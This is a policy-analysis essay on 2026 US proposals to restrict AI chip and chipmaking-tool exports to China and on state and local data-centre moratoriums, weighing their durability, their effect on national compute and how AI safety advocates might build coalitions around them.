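In December, the Chip Security Act's terms reportedly required location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips abroad. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three bills, said that any exported chip "should be tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

The original bill would have required chips to be "outfitted with" a security mechanism within 180 days. A redraft, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), allowed a year and required only that a mechanism "secure" them. The new wording allows software or checks outside the chip, so manufacturers may not have to redesign anything. This is partly an improvement, since it does not force everyone to buy one kind of device. But monitoring an inventory may mean little more than checking a company's own records, which a smuggler can falsify more easily than a location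 signal.

Representative Bill Huizenga, one of the bill's House sponsors, said it had benefited from technical help from the administration and from "industry feedback", according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC Advances Chip Security Act*.

Nvidia has already begun to adapt. On 30 November it announced that "neocloud" customers (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Faisal reports that this software can track processors for government audits. If the Commerce Department accepts the software as sufficient, complying with the law will cost Nvidia little, while smaller chipmakers may need to develop something similar. Nvidia could even come to defend tracking, although it would probably prefer to run the tracking itself.

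The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the House version would require only $12 million of spending by 2031. Clean-energy credits were repealed to pay for tax cuts, but nobody will repeal this law for that reason because doing so would save so little. Congress would still have to provide the money, though, and a tracking law without funding for investigators could survive for years without helping to catch many smugglers.

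### The MATCH Act

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. American companies already face strict limits on what they can sell to Chinese chip factories, but Dutch and Japanese companies have had more freedom. According to FDD Action (2026), Chinese chipmakers have imported hundreds of older lithography machines that use deep ultraviolet light, and have used them to print finer circuits by exposing each layer several times.

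The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) gave allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their machines. The act claimed authority over any machine with any American content or a chip made using American technology, which would cover nearly all modern machines.

The bill also required a licence to service machines in the most sensitive Chinese factories, with a policy of refusing it. This may matter more than a ban on sales, which stops a factory from expanding, because a ban on repairs and software updates can eventually shut down machines the factory already owns.

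In June Representative Michael Baumgartner proposed a milder version as an amendment to the House's defence bill (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). It gave allies 240 days and expired after five years. Servicing still needed a licence, but the main provisions no longer required officials to refuse one. The December terms return to 150 days but reportedly keep the softer approach to servicing. An earlier amendment had removed a countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which carve circuits at very low temperatures, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

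| Provision | Stricter version | Later version | Who gains from the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of Blackwell-class chips to China | Banned with no end date (April 2026) | Banned for at least 18 months (December) | Nvidia, Chinese buyers and any president who wants discretion |
| Securing exported chips | Mechanism fitted within 180 days | Tracking or inventory monitoring (December) | Chipmakers |
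| Servicing restricted machines | Policy of refusing licences (April 2026) | American permission required (December) | ASML, Tokyo Electron and Chinese factories |
| Cryogenic etching tools | Countrywide ban | No countrywide ban | Makers of these tools |

Negotiators had made or proposed nearly all of these concessions before the scandal. The scandal helped the bills advance but apparently did not reverse the concessions. The sponsors may have decided that a weaker law was better than another failure.

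### What Nvidia and ASML could lose

The ban on Blackwells would cost Nvidia little at first, because BIS already prohibits those sales. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, where it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in its latest quarter. Nvidia would mainly lose the chance that BIS might later reopen the market. Because the ban would affect so little of its current income, Nvidia has less reason to fight the law now than it will when the ban is about to expire.

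ASML has more to lose immediately. It expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year. The bills would still allow some of those sales, because some customers make older kinds of chip, but losing even a quarter of its Chinese sales would cut ASML's total revenue by about 5%. The change on servicing was therefore very valuable to ASML, which can keep earning money from machines already in China for as long as American officials approve the work.

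American toolmakers have reason to welcome the MATCH Act because it would restrict competitors that can now make sales American companies cannot. One supporter quoted in Congressman Michael Baumgartner's *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* promised a "level playing field" for American and allied toolmakers, as well as jobs. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* used a similar phrase about American technology in its headline. The June text also barred the Commerce Secretary from granting allies extra time in a way that harmed American companies' technological lead over them.

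But the government could also equalize the rules by loosening American controls. That would suit American toolmakers at least as well, because they could then sell more to China. The toolmakers are therefore good allies for making Dutch and Japanese rules match American ones, but not for keeping the rules strict.

### What allied toolmakers will do

ASML, Nikon and Canon are among the main targets of the MATCH Act, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The three companies will probably try to sell as much as they can before the deadline. The drafters expected this, since both versions require officials to explain how they will prevent Chinese stockpiling if they give an ally more time.

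The toolmakers could also try to remove American parts, as European satellite makers did, but that will be much harder. A satellite company could find a European supplier for each restricted component, but a lithography machine contains many chips, and the bill covers foreign chips made with American technology. Designing around this rule could take many years, if it is possible at all.

Their best option is probably to lobby their own governments for controls that look equivalent to the American ones but are lenient in practice. Under the June text, the United States could lift its controls on an ally's machines once that ally adopted its own controls. It would have to restore them if the ally seriously weakened its rules, including by granting licences too freely. This safeguard is sensible, but it depends on American officials being willing to accuse a friendly government of cheating.

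China will press in the other direction. Beijing denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains when they entered the Senate's package in July (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The Trump administration had already shelved one extension of its blacklist after a Chinese threat, so allied governments may doubt that Washington would hold firm if China retaliated against them.

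Both versions of the MATCH Act exempt existing foreign-owned factories in China. These factories could keep buying advanced tools, while new or Chinese-owned competitors could not. The exemption spares allied chipmakers a sudden loss, but it also gives them a reason to keep their Chinese factories open.

### Safety or rivalry?

The bills' stated purposes are about competition with China. The AI OVERWATCH Act calls for a plan to "win the artificial intelligence race". The MATCH Act refers to "military affairs and the balance of power". The first aim listed in U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) is for American technology to be the foundation of the world's AI. Slowing dangerous AI development in the United States would meet none of these aims.

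This matters when officials interpret the laws. An official deciding on an H200 licence would consider Chinese military uses and American supply, but would have no instruction to ask whether the chips might help train a model that nobody could control. Safety supporters could not easily argue that such a licence defeated the law's purpose, because preventing uncontrollable AI is not one of its stated purposes.

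The bills could still be useful to safety supporters. A system for tracking exported chips would provide part of the record that Barnett wants for a worldwide limit on training, although it would not cover the much larger number of chips in the United States. Controls on equipment could slow the growth of Chinese chip factories, which would make any future inspections easier. But the package also includes a victory strategy, which safety supporters would find much harder to welcome if it encouraged faster American development.

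### What happens after 18 months?

If the defence law passes in December 2026, the ban on Blackwell sales will expire around June 2028. Trump will still be in office then, and BIS could either continue the ban by regulation, as it does now, or start approving sales.

Because the chip ban has an expiry date, its supporters will have to act to keep it. The satellite law of 1998 lasted because its supporters only had to stop Congress from voting for repeal, but the chip ban will lapse unless both houses renew it. Congress usually finishes the defence law in December, so supporters will have to win renewal in December 2027, six months before the ban expires, or risk a gap until late 2028.

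By then Nvidia will have newer products, and it can argue that Blackwells are obsolete. The administration made a similar argument for the H200 once American buyers had moved on to Blackwells. Those who support the ban on security grounds can reply that an old American chip may still be far better than anything Chinese factories make in large numbers. In November, several senators cited estimates that Chinese AI trailed American AI by six to nine months. If the gap is narrower in 2028, the ban's supporters will have a stronger reason to renew it, but its opponents will say it failed.

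The Megaspeed scandal will do little to help keep the restrictions in place by 2028. Unless investigators find something new, few voters will remember it, and the members of Congress who turned against Nvidia under pressure may lose interest. China hawks in both parties will still care. Cloud companies will too if chips are scarce, but if they have all the Blackwells they can use, a sale to China won't hurt them.

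The MATCH and Chip Security Acts are more likely than the Blackwell ban to have lasting defenders. American toolmakers will want their foreign competitors to stay under the same rules, and companies that sell tracking systems will want demand for those systems to continue. Neither group has the same interest in extending the Blackwell ban, which does more than either of the other two bills to keep the most powerful chips out of China immediately. The ban's supporters would be wise to seek renewal in 2027, while it is still in force, rather than ask Congress to restore it after it lapses.

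## Data-centre moratoriums and the division among unions

The chip bills would limit what China can buy, but not how many data centres American companies can build. Moratoriums on data centres would limit compute in the United States, and many voters support them. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. But most of the campaigners are worried about electricity bills, water and noise, which a developer can address without giving up any compute.

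### What the federal bill would stop

Bernie Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act (S. 4214), begins with sixteen findings, most of which concern lost jobs, dangerous AI or the case for a pause. Only one, about a Meta site in Louisiana, concerns a data centre's size and electricity use.

The bill would stop companies from building or upgrading any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase it does not define. It would also cover sites of more than 20 megawatts (MW) that have the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. Connected sites with the same owner would count as one, so a company could not avoid the moratorium by splitting a large project into small ones.

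To end the pause, Congress would have to pass one or more laws that met eight conditions:

| Concern | What the new laws would have to ensure |
|---|---|
| Safety | Federal officials review and approve AI products before release |
| Workers | Policies prevent AI from displacing workers; the public shares in AI companies' wealth; new data centres create union jobs |
| Electricity bills | New data centres do not raise them |
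| Environment | New data centres do not worsen climate change or harm the environment |
| Local control | Communities can approve or reject each project |
| Subsidies | New data centres receive none |

One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the pause. No agency could lift it, and it would not expire, so its supporters could keep it in place just by preventing a vote, as supporters of the satellite law did for almost 14 years. But a later Congress could repeal the pause without meeting the conditions.

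The safety condition requires a review before a company releases a product, but a dangerous model could do harm earlier, while its developer was still training it or using it privately. None of the eight conditions would limit compute after the pause, so Congress could meet them all and still let companies train models of any size.

The bill's ban on hardware exports would also make it harder for companies to build abroad instead, which none of the state measures could do.

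Representative Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, in June, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). It went to the Energy and Commerce and Foreign Affairs committees. The Associated Press called the proposal unlikely to advance in either chamber in a story carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). Both bills will lapse in early January unless Congress passes them.

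### What the governors ordered

Governors have moved much faster than Congress. The governors of New York, Texas and Pennsylvania acted within five weeks in the summer of 2026, and none made AI safety a condition.

| State | What the governor restricted | What ends the restriction or satisfies it |
|---|---|---|
| New York, 14 July | State environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more | A final environmental study and findings |
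| Texas, 3 August | Connections to the grid | An audit of each project |
| Pennsylvania, 18 August | Fast permits and tax breaks for data centres above 25 MW | The developer's signature on a binding agreement |

Governor Kathy Hochul of New York gave local reasons for the pause, saying that "progress shouldn't arrive with a higher utility bill", a depleted water supply or noise (King, 2026, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*). The pause does not affect local permits, or applications that state officials had already judged complete (DLA Piper, 2026, *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York*). Hochul's office said the pause would last up to a year, but the order itself sets no such limit (Jones Day, 2026, *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*).

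The New York legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June. It would apply some rules to sites as small as 1 MW and require large data centres to fund programmes in surrounding towns. A few weeks before the order, Hochul had said that data centres were "a local decision for municipalities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Hochul to sign one-year ban on data center construction*. The order let her respond to the legislature without signing its bill. The bill was still awaiting her decision on 2 September, according to Hughes' (2026) *Curbs on data centers top list of bills awaiting Hochul*. Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S* predicts a veto by the end of the year.

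The bill passed by 44 votes to 16 in the state Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly. Overriding a veto takes 42 votes in the Senate and 100 in the Assembly, so supporters could lose only two votes in each house. Some Democrats who voted for the bill might not vote to override a Democratic governor.

In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit that officials had to finish before any data-centre project could move forward. Developers had to disclose their public subsidies, power and water sources, plans to protect neighbours, and owners, according to *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (Texas Governor's Office, 2026). They did not have to say what they would compute. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that the state's grid operator had already planned to audit some proposals, and that Abbott's order changed the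 timetable and added requirements.

Abbott also halted environmental permits in September, but in November he lost the governorship to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium that would last until Texas passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. ERCOT's data-centre audit was due to finish by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*), so Abbott's pause could end shortly before Hinojosa's begins.

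Pennsylvania's order sets terms for building data centres. Governor Josh Shapiro said that developers who refused them would have "no pathway" to the approvals they needed (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, *Gov. Shapiro's Remarks at Signing Ceremony*). However, *Executive Order 2026-05* (Pennsylvania Governor's Office, 2026) still allows these developers to get permits through a slower process. Officials will not start reviewing their applications until the developers have all their local approvals and any water permits, and will not issue any permit until every application for the project has been reviewed. Developers who refuse the terms also lose a sales-tax exemption, which may well be the bigger penalty.

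Cut-off dates and exemptions in such measures can help particular companies. A New York developer whose application was complete on 13 July can build while later rivals wait. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium earlier in 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it did not exempt a project already under contract, according to Good Good Good's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul establishes the nation's first statewide moratorium*. With that exemption, the project's developer would have faced no new competitors in the state while the moratorium lasted. Maine's next governor, Hannah Pingree, has also called for a pause.

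### What voters rejected

CNBC reported 41 ballot measures in 10 states, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Ruddock (2026) counts 13 states in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Ohio held 21 of the votes.

The measures varied. Granville, Urbana and several other Ohio towns banned data centres outright, while Sunbury and three others banned only those using more than 25 MW (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). A Wisconsin community will now require a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. Some measures in Illinois and New Jersey were only advisory. The industry's one success was in Harwood, North Dakota, which rejected an extra review of industrial projects, including data centres.

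Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that residents of Piqua, Ohio, also voted to remove the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed Meta's planned site of up to 1.4 gigawatts (GW) there. Other local politicians are likely to remember these removals longer than any vote total.

Some of these local bans could last for decades. Several Ohio towns, and Edgewater in Florida, wrote theirs into their charters, so undoing them will generally take another public vote. Even close referendums often settle policy for years, and several of the Ohio bans won more than 70% of the vote. But a town can only ban data centres within its own boundaries, so the most durable restrictions also do the least to limit national compute.

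The 41 places were not typical, because measures are more likely to reach the ballot where opponents are well organised. Polls give a better idea of opinion elsewhere:

- In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.
- In a Bowling Green State University poll in October, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction.
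- An Annenberg Public Policy Center poll found 61% opposed to new construction, up 12 points in four months, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development*.

None of these three questions asked people for their reasons. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concerns about energy bills, land use and local control. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses utility costs and pollution, which Black environmental organisers had campaigned against for years. An organiser told Ruddock that people in rural Texas resented billions going to data centres while officials said there was no money for schools.

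Many voters worry about AI safety, and earlier polls in Iowa and Ohio found that voters put it ahead of winning the AI race. But this doesn't show that safety is why they oppose a data centre nearby. Someone who feared human extinction would object just as much to one three states away, and the ballot measures could not test whether voters would.

### Why unions are divided

In Jacobin in August 2026, Ginny Hogan described a split between blue-collar and white-collar workers. The split is partly about timing, because construction workers gain now, while other workers fear losing their jobs later. The electrical workers' union has campaigned against bans, and building trades have made agreements with OpenAI and other AI companies.

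Suppose a proposed site would employ 1,000 construction workers and hold 1% of the country's AI compute, and that AI threatens a million jobs elsewhere. If the town cancels the site, each of the 1,000 loses a job they could have started next month. Even if 1% less compute meant 1% fewer lost jobs, each of the million would be only one percentage point less likely to lose theirs, and they would gain nothing if the company built the site in the next county instead. The construction workers therefore have much more reason to attend the town's meeting about the site.

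A screenwriters' or drivers' union therefore has little to gain from fighting a single project, but a national limit could help its members. A national limit would also hurt the building trades more than a local or state one, because their members could not follow the work to another state. The two groups of unions are thus most divided over national limits, the kind of restriction that safety supporters would find most useful.

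Sanders's bill tries to reconcile the unions by requiring union jobs, prevailing wages and apprenticeships at data centres built after the pause. The timing is bad for the trades, because an AI company can sign a labour agreement immediately. Under the bill, an electrician would give up work now in return for better-protected work after Congress had passed laws on AI safety, automation and electricity prices, which might take years.

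New York's order is easier for the trades to accept. Hochul told the state's development agency to help towns negotiate over union labour, local hiring and agreed terms for construction work. The stricter New York bill would make some labour standards compulsory for data centres of 5 MW or more, though the trades can gain from either set of terms only if data centres are built.

Some unions have also joined AI companies in the group on data-centre standards that Nichols described in Axios. Unions are respectable allies who can make the case on wages, which lets the companies avoid discussing their profits. The unions may sincerely believe what they say, but the arrangement still works much like one of Yandle's coalitions, except that its members have united to oppose a restriction.

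White-collar workers aren't being offered a comparable deal. A construction agreement can guarantee an electrician's wage, but it can't stop a company from using the finished data centre to run AI that writes scripts.

### How a settlement could end the campaign

If a developer agreed to pay for its own power and grid connections, reuse its cooling water, quieten its generators and hire union labour, most of its opponents would have what they asked for, but the site would run as many chips as before.

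Officials have already drafted much of this settlement. In June, Abbott told the Texas utility commission to make data centres fully fund the electrical infrastructure they need (Texas Governor's Office, *Governor Abbott Directs PUC And ERCOT To Shield Texans*, 2026). New York is considering upfront payments from data centres and an insurance pool to protect other customers. Pennsylvania wants utilities to cut power to data centres first in an emergency, unless they have secured enough new supply to meet their whole demand.

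Shapiro's order also notes that seven of the largest AI companies have signed a pledge to supply or buy new power and pay for the grid upgrades they need. The pledge isn't binding, so governors want enforceable versions. That the companies signed it suggests they think they can afford the cost.

Delay may cost developers more than a settlement would. The research firm BNEF estimated that the Texas audit could delay 49.8 GW of data centres and cost projects up to $15 billion (Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*), or up to about $300 million per gigawatt. At that upper estimate, the developer of a one-gigawatt site would save money by paying any settlement below $300 million that ended the delay.

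Some environmental groups are already fairly content. Evergreen Action's *Governor Shapiro Signs Executive Order Ensuring Data Centers Won’t Get Free Ride* (2026) praised Pennsylvania's terms because they make data centres cover their own costs and help new clean energy projects. A Vote Solar organiser quoted in the Pennsylvania Governor's Office's *What They Are Saying* also welcomed the order but said that critical work remained. If data centres have to buy clean power, groups that want more clean power gain something from each new site.

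Towns could change sides too, through policy feedback that favours more compute. New York's planned framework includes community investment funds, and a town that pays for its fire station out of such a fund would have a reason to welcome the next data-centre expansion.

The settlement can be weakened later. In September, the Texas utility commission adopted connection rules that dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave projects longer to meet their deadlines (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). Residents could lose much of what they bargained for after the campaign that won it has ended.

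So far, though, promises have not calmed voters. Seven companies had signed the pledge by August, but three quarters of voters in November still opposed a data centre in their community. Some people do not want an enormous industrial building near their homes, whoever pays for the electricity. Others have several objections. NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supported the stricter New York bill, complained about water, air pollution, jobs and electricity bills. A developer would need to satisfy enough of these people just to reduce the opposition, and even that might not be possible in a town like Granville.

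A settlement is more likely to work at state level. A governor needs only enough support to replace a ban with conditions, and can let the most hostile towns keep their own bans.

### How much compute would the limits stop?

A blocked site reduces national compute only if the company can't put the same chips somewhere else. The share of planned new capacity that the country loses is

*L* = *s* × *b* × (1 − *r*)

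Here *s* is the share of planned capacity in states that restrict data centres, *b* is the share of that capacity those states block, and *r* is the share of the blocked capacity that companies replace, at other sites or by fitting more into existing ones. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs estimates that about 45% of planned American capacity is in states likely to restrict data centres. The table uses that figure for *s*.

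| Share of capacity blocked in those states | Loss if companies replace 80% | Loss if they replace half | Loss if they replace none |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| Half | 5% | 11% | 23% |
| All | 9% | 23% | 45% |

The true figure is probably near the top left. States are unlikely to block everything, since most of the pauses are temporary and some large sites are well under way. Two Texas sites under construction, Stargate Frontier and Nexus Hubbard, are together meant to reach 8.2 GW. All the data-centre requests in New York's connection queue came to nearly 12 GW in May.

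Companies can also replace much of the capacity they lose to restrictions. More than half of planned capacity is in states that Goldman does not expect to restrict it, and developers can move, as the one that left Matthews, North Carolina, planned to. Existing sites can get more compute from the same electricity. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H100 has about 3.2 times the processing score of an A100 and draws up to 1.75 times the power, so a site that replaced A100s with H100s could get about 1.8 times the compute without a bigger power connection. Companies would have made many of these upgrades anyway, and only those prompted by the restrictions count towards *r*.

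Planned capacity is a doubtful basis for estimating how much compute a moratorium prevents, because blocking a project that would never have been built makes no difference. Texas had requests for 474 GW of power, more than five times its record peak demand, and about 90% of the new requests were from data centres. Shapiro's order calls most Pennsylvania proposals speculative. Reports put the number of proposals above 100, but officials had received permit applications for only 20.

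Chips may also be scarcer than sites. If memory and packaging limit how many AI chips the world can make, as they did in 2025, companies will install every chip they can get as long as there is room somewhere. The moratoriums would then change where chips are installed but barely affect the total number. They would reduce that number only if power and buildings became scarcer than chips.

Even a real loss of compute would cause only a short delay. At the slowest rate of algorithmic progress Barnett cites, threefold a year, a developer with 5% less compute would reach a given level of AI ability about two and a half weeks late, and one with 23% less almost three months late. The delay might be shorter for the leading developers, since a company short of compute can cut its least valuable uses first and protect its biggest training runs. But researchers need compute to find better algorithms,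 so a severe shortage could also slow algorithmic progress.

### What delay and leverage are worth

Supporters of moratoriums can reply that these estimates assume the movement has stopped growing. Loudoun County, Virginia, one of the industry's most important locations, voted in September to pause new applications, according to a headline on the page for DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. As more states join, *s* rises and *r* falls, because companies have fewer places to go. If states with 80% of planned capacity blocked half of it and companies could replace only 30% of that, the country would lose 28% of its planned growth. The reply is fair, but companies could still build abroad unless Congress also passed something like Sanders's export ban.

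The better reply is that moratoriums give the public something to bargain with. An AI company can't ignore a county that refuses a permit the way it can ignore a petition about extinction. Hochul dropped her opposition to a statewide approach within weeks of the legislature's vote. Both candidates for governor of Pennsylvania wanted tighter limits, and the Republican, Stacy Garrity, called for a pause. A network of campaign groups linked to the AI industry spent millions on the elections but achieved little, according to Ruddock. Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, called the revolt an early sign of a much bigger upheaval over AI.

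Politicians have so far responded to this pressure with cheaper electricity, cleaner water, union jobs and fewer tax breaks, because most campaigners asked for these. Ruddock also warns that one issue rarely decides a statewide election, and many voters in November were thinking about the price of food and petrol. Safety groups may be wrong to expect the same voters to demand limits on AI training.

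The measures produce some information that safety supporters could use. Pennsylvania will publish a map of proposed data centres and wants yearly reports on each operating site's energy use and on any company that uses at least half of the site's capacity. Sanders's bill would let the Energy Department inspect sites and demand documents. Barnett's plan depends on governments knowing where the large clusters are, and these records would help them begin to find out, although electricity use is only a rough guide to compute. The reporting requirements could also outlast the moratoriums, since a developer that has settled with its neighbours has little reason to oppose reporting its electricity use.

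Leverage is greatest before a settlement, while companies are still waiting for permission to build. The Texas legislative session that could settle Hinojosa's moratorium ends in mid-2027. The new laws Hinojosa wants do not cover AI safety.

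## Choosing allies and writing safeguards

Safety supporters who want Texas's next data-centre laws to cover AI safety are too few to win such a clause alone, so they need to find allies by mid-2027. They face the same problem in Washington. In both places, they have to decide how many partners to bring in and what to write into a rule so that it still serves its purpose after some partners lose interest.

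### Do diverse coalitions win?

In *When Diversity Works*, Junk (2019) compared 122 lobbying coalitions on 50 political issues in five European countries, counting a coalition as successful if it got the policy it wanted. Coalitions that combined different kinds of interest, such as businesses and charities, did significantly better than more uniform ones on issues that attracted many lobbyists, but worse on those that attracted few. Junk theorizes that politicians want broad support when a decision could cause them trouble, and that outside pressure gives unlikely partners a reason to cooperate.

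Diverse support also helps bills in Congress. In LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress*, Geoff Lorenz describes a study of more than 4,700 bills from 2005 to 2014. Committees were more likely to take up a bill for amendment or send it to the full chamber if its supporters came from many industries and causes. Large coalitions did no better than small ones, and campaign contributions made almost no difference. Lorenz thinks committee chairs have little time and treat varied support as a sign that a bill could survive the later stages. The groups that unsuccessfully opposed the 2017 tax cuts, for example, outnumbered the supporters but were less varied.

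*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined nearly 350 rules proposed by federal agencies and measured how much wording from a coalition's comments appeared in the final version. Coalitions of different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil-liberties group, had more influence, but combining Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning groups did not increase it. Matching text is a good way to detect small technical changes, but a coalition can also score well by asking for what officials already meant to write. Dwidar later studied 1,700 coalitions that campaigned for social, racial and economic justice. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Power to the Partners*, the successful ones had varied members and a structure that helped them learn and adapt.

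*Strange Bedfellows* (Phinney 2017) describes the closest parallel to safety supporters, groups that lobbied for poor Americans before the 1996 welfare reform. These groups had little money, so they worked with very different partners, cooperating on some issues but not others.

These studies offer much more evidence about winning a rule than about keeping it. Lorenz tracked bills only until they left committee, and Dwidar's 2021 study ended with the published rule. Gause and Lorenz point out that Congress may authorise a programme that officials then barely carry out, so a group that wants lasting results may have to lobby several parts of government. A mixed coalition may not stay together for that long. The political scientist Jesse Crosson told Grossmann (2025), in *Counterproductive interest group polarization*, that alliances across party lines work as well as ever but are harder to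 assemble and maintain, because each party now expects loyalty from its allies.

Passing a widely debated compute restriction probably takes a wide coalition. Setting and updating the threshold afterwards draws little public attention, and Junk's results suggest that a wide coalition could be a handicap at that stage.

### Should safety supporters join the data-centre campaign?

The campaign's main attraction is its size. The largest AI safety protest in American history, held in San Francisco in March 2026, drew about 200 people (Understanding AI). By June, more than 800 groups in 49 states were opposing about 1,500 planned data centres (Spotlight PA, 2026). When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton began warning about the technology in 2023, he had no public backlash to build on, according to Fortune (2026).

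In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First argues that safety advocates can't match the industry's money and influence by persuasion alone, and need allies who already have power. Congress will legislate on AI anyway, so it will probably ignore groups that stay away. In a poll the article cites, existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group, so a majority for a strict limit would almost certainly have to include people with other worries.

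Local campaigns also have leverage. Developers cancelled more than 25 data center projects in 2025 after local opposition, and 40% of contested projects ended in cancellation, according to figures in Understanding AI. But Schneier and Sanders think most of these victories are over speculative, early-stage proposals (*The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, 2026). When officials in Saline Township, Michigan, rejected a site backed by OpenAI and Oracle, the developers sued the town of 3,000 people and forced a settlement that let them build.

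Masley, a blogger who fears advanced AI but also rebuts exaggerated claims about data centres, doubts that the campaign against them will do much for safety. He cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by 5 to 10 hours, even if companies built none of the blocked sites elsewhere. Companies train their leading models at perhaps a dozen sites, and Masley knows of no campaign that has blocked one, so a shortage of data centres would mainly make AI slower and more expensive for ordinary users. He also worries that voters will give politicians credit for a moratorium and stop asking for rules on the models themselves. Singapore's experience supports the doubts about limiting compute this way. It paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, but building continued in neighbouring countries, according to Asterisk.

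Another objection is that the campaign could tie AI safety to one wing of one party. Leicht notes in *Press Play To Continue* that moderate Democrats did not offer a milder version of Sanders's bill. Some attacked it within hours, calling it "idiocy" and "China First". Even Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders's closest ally, has been selective. Her chief of staff pointed to the House moratorium bill but declined to comment on halting AI technology itself, according to Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

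Leicht also expects safety supporters to be among the weakest negotiators when a broad coalition settles the details. They might get the pause on construction but lose the export ban. Some partners reject the safety argument altogether. Schneier and Nathan Sanders support the campaign as a starting point but dismiss AI companies' talk of safety as mostly marketing, and they want campaigners to focus on corporate power.

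Some groups have nevertheless moved towards the safety supporters. PauseAI and the Future of Life Institute signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside a teachers' union, an actors' union and Christian organisations. In November, Schlosberg and Jones (2026), two staff members of Food & Water Watch, went beyond data centres in *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* and warned of threats to the economy, democracy and the planet. This is encouraging for McCoy's side, but signing a declaration is easy and doesn't show what a group would give up in a negotiation.

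McCoy is right that safety supporters need more people on their side, and Masley and Leicht are right that moratoriums are a poor way to use that support. The best course is probably to cooperate on particular provisions, as Phinney's groups did. Residents, unions and safety supporters could all back compulsory reports on who uses each large data centre and how much electricity it takes. Safety supporters could do that without repeating claims about water that they believe are false.

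A broad alliance is also better at blocking policies than at creating them. Leicht gives the example of a proposed federal ban on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove from a bill in 2025. People with very different motives could oppose the ban together because they did not have to agree on what should replace it. Supporters of a compute restriction can therefore draft it so that their allies only have to block its repeal.

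### What each safeguard prevents and costs

A measurable purpose makes it harder for officials to keep a rule while changing what it is for. The U.S. Senate draft of Sanders's bill would halt construction until new legislation "safeguards the public from the dangers of artificial intelligence", and people could argue endlessly about whether that condition had been met. A chip law could instead commit the government to keeping China's share of the world's AI compute below a stated percentage. With that target, the law would not need to require one method, the way Congress required scrubbers. It would lose votes, though, because partners with different fears would have to agree on a number. The partners could list several purposes and make officials report on each one.

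Any compute limit written into law will go out of date. Leicht's *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* points out that a movement organised around a training threshold of 10^25 operations would have been making an unworkable demand by September 2025. A technical body could test new chips and models every six months and adjust the limit. Its tests would also give officials better evidence than industry forecasts. But many of the people who understand the subject work for AI companies or may want to later. Congress could ban members of the body from owning AI shares and make them publish their measurements, though strict rules would leave fewer qualified candidates.

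Notice to Congress is supposed to prevent sudden loosening, such as the reversal on Nvidia's H20. The computer-threshold notices of the 1990s achieved little because even a poor report met the requirement. A better clause would make an increase in the threshold invalid unless the report contained specific findings. Congress could not give itself a veto instead, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that overturning such decisions requires a new law.

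Agencies can also make a change hard to notice. In the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy* (2019), the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter reports that agencies write longer, less readable rules when interest groups are watching and courts are likely to step in, and that they wait for a favourable political moment to publish. Congress should therefore require a one-page summary of each change, giving the old limit, the new limit and the reason. The waiting period will cost exporters some sales when the loosening is justified.

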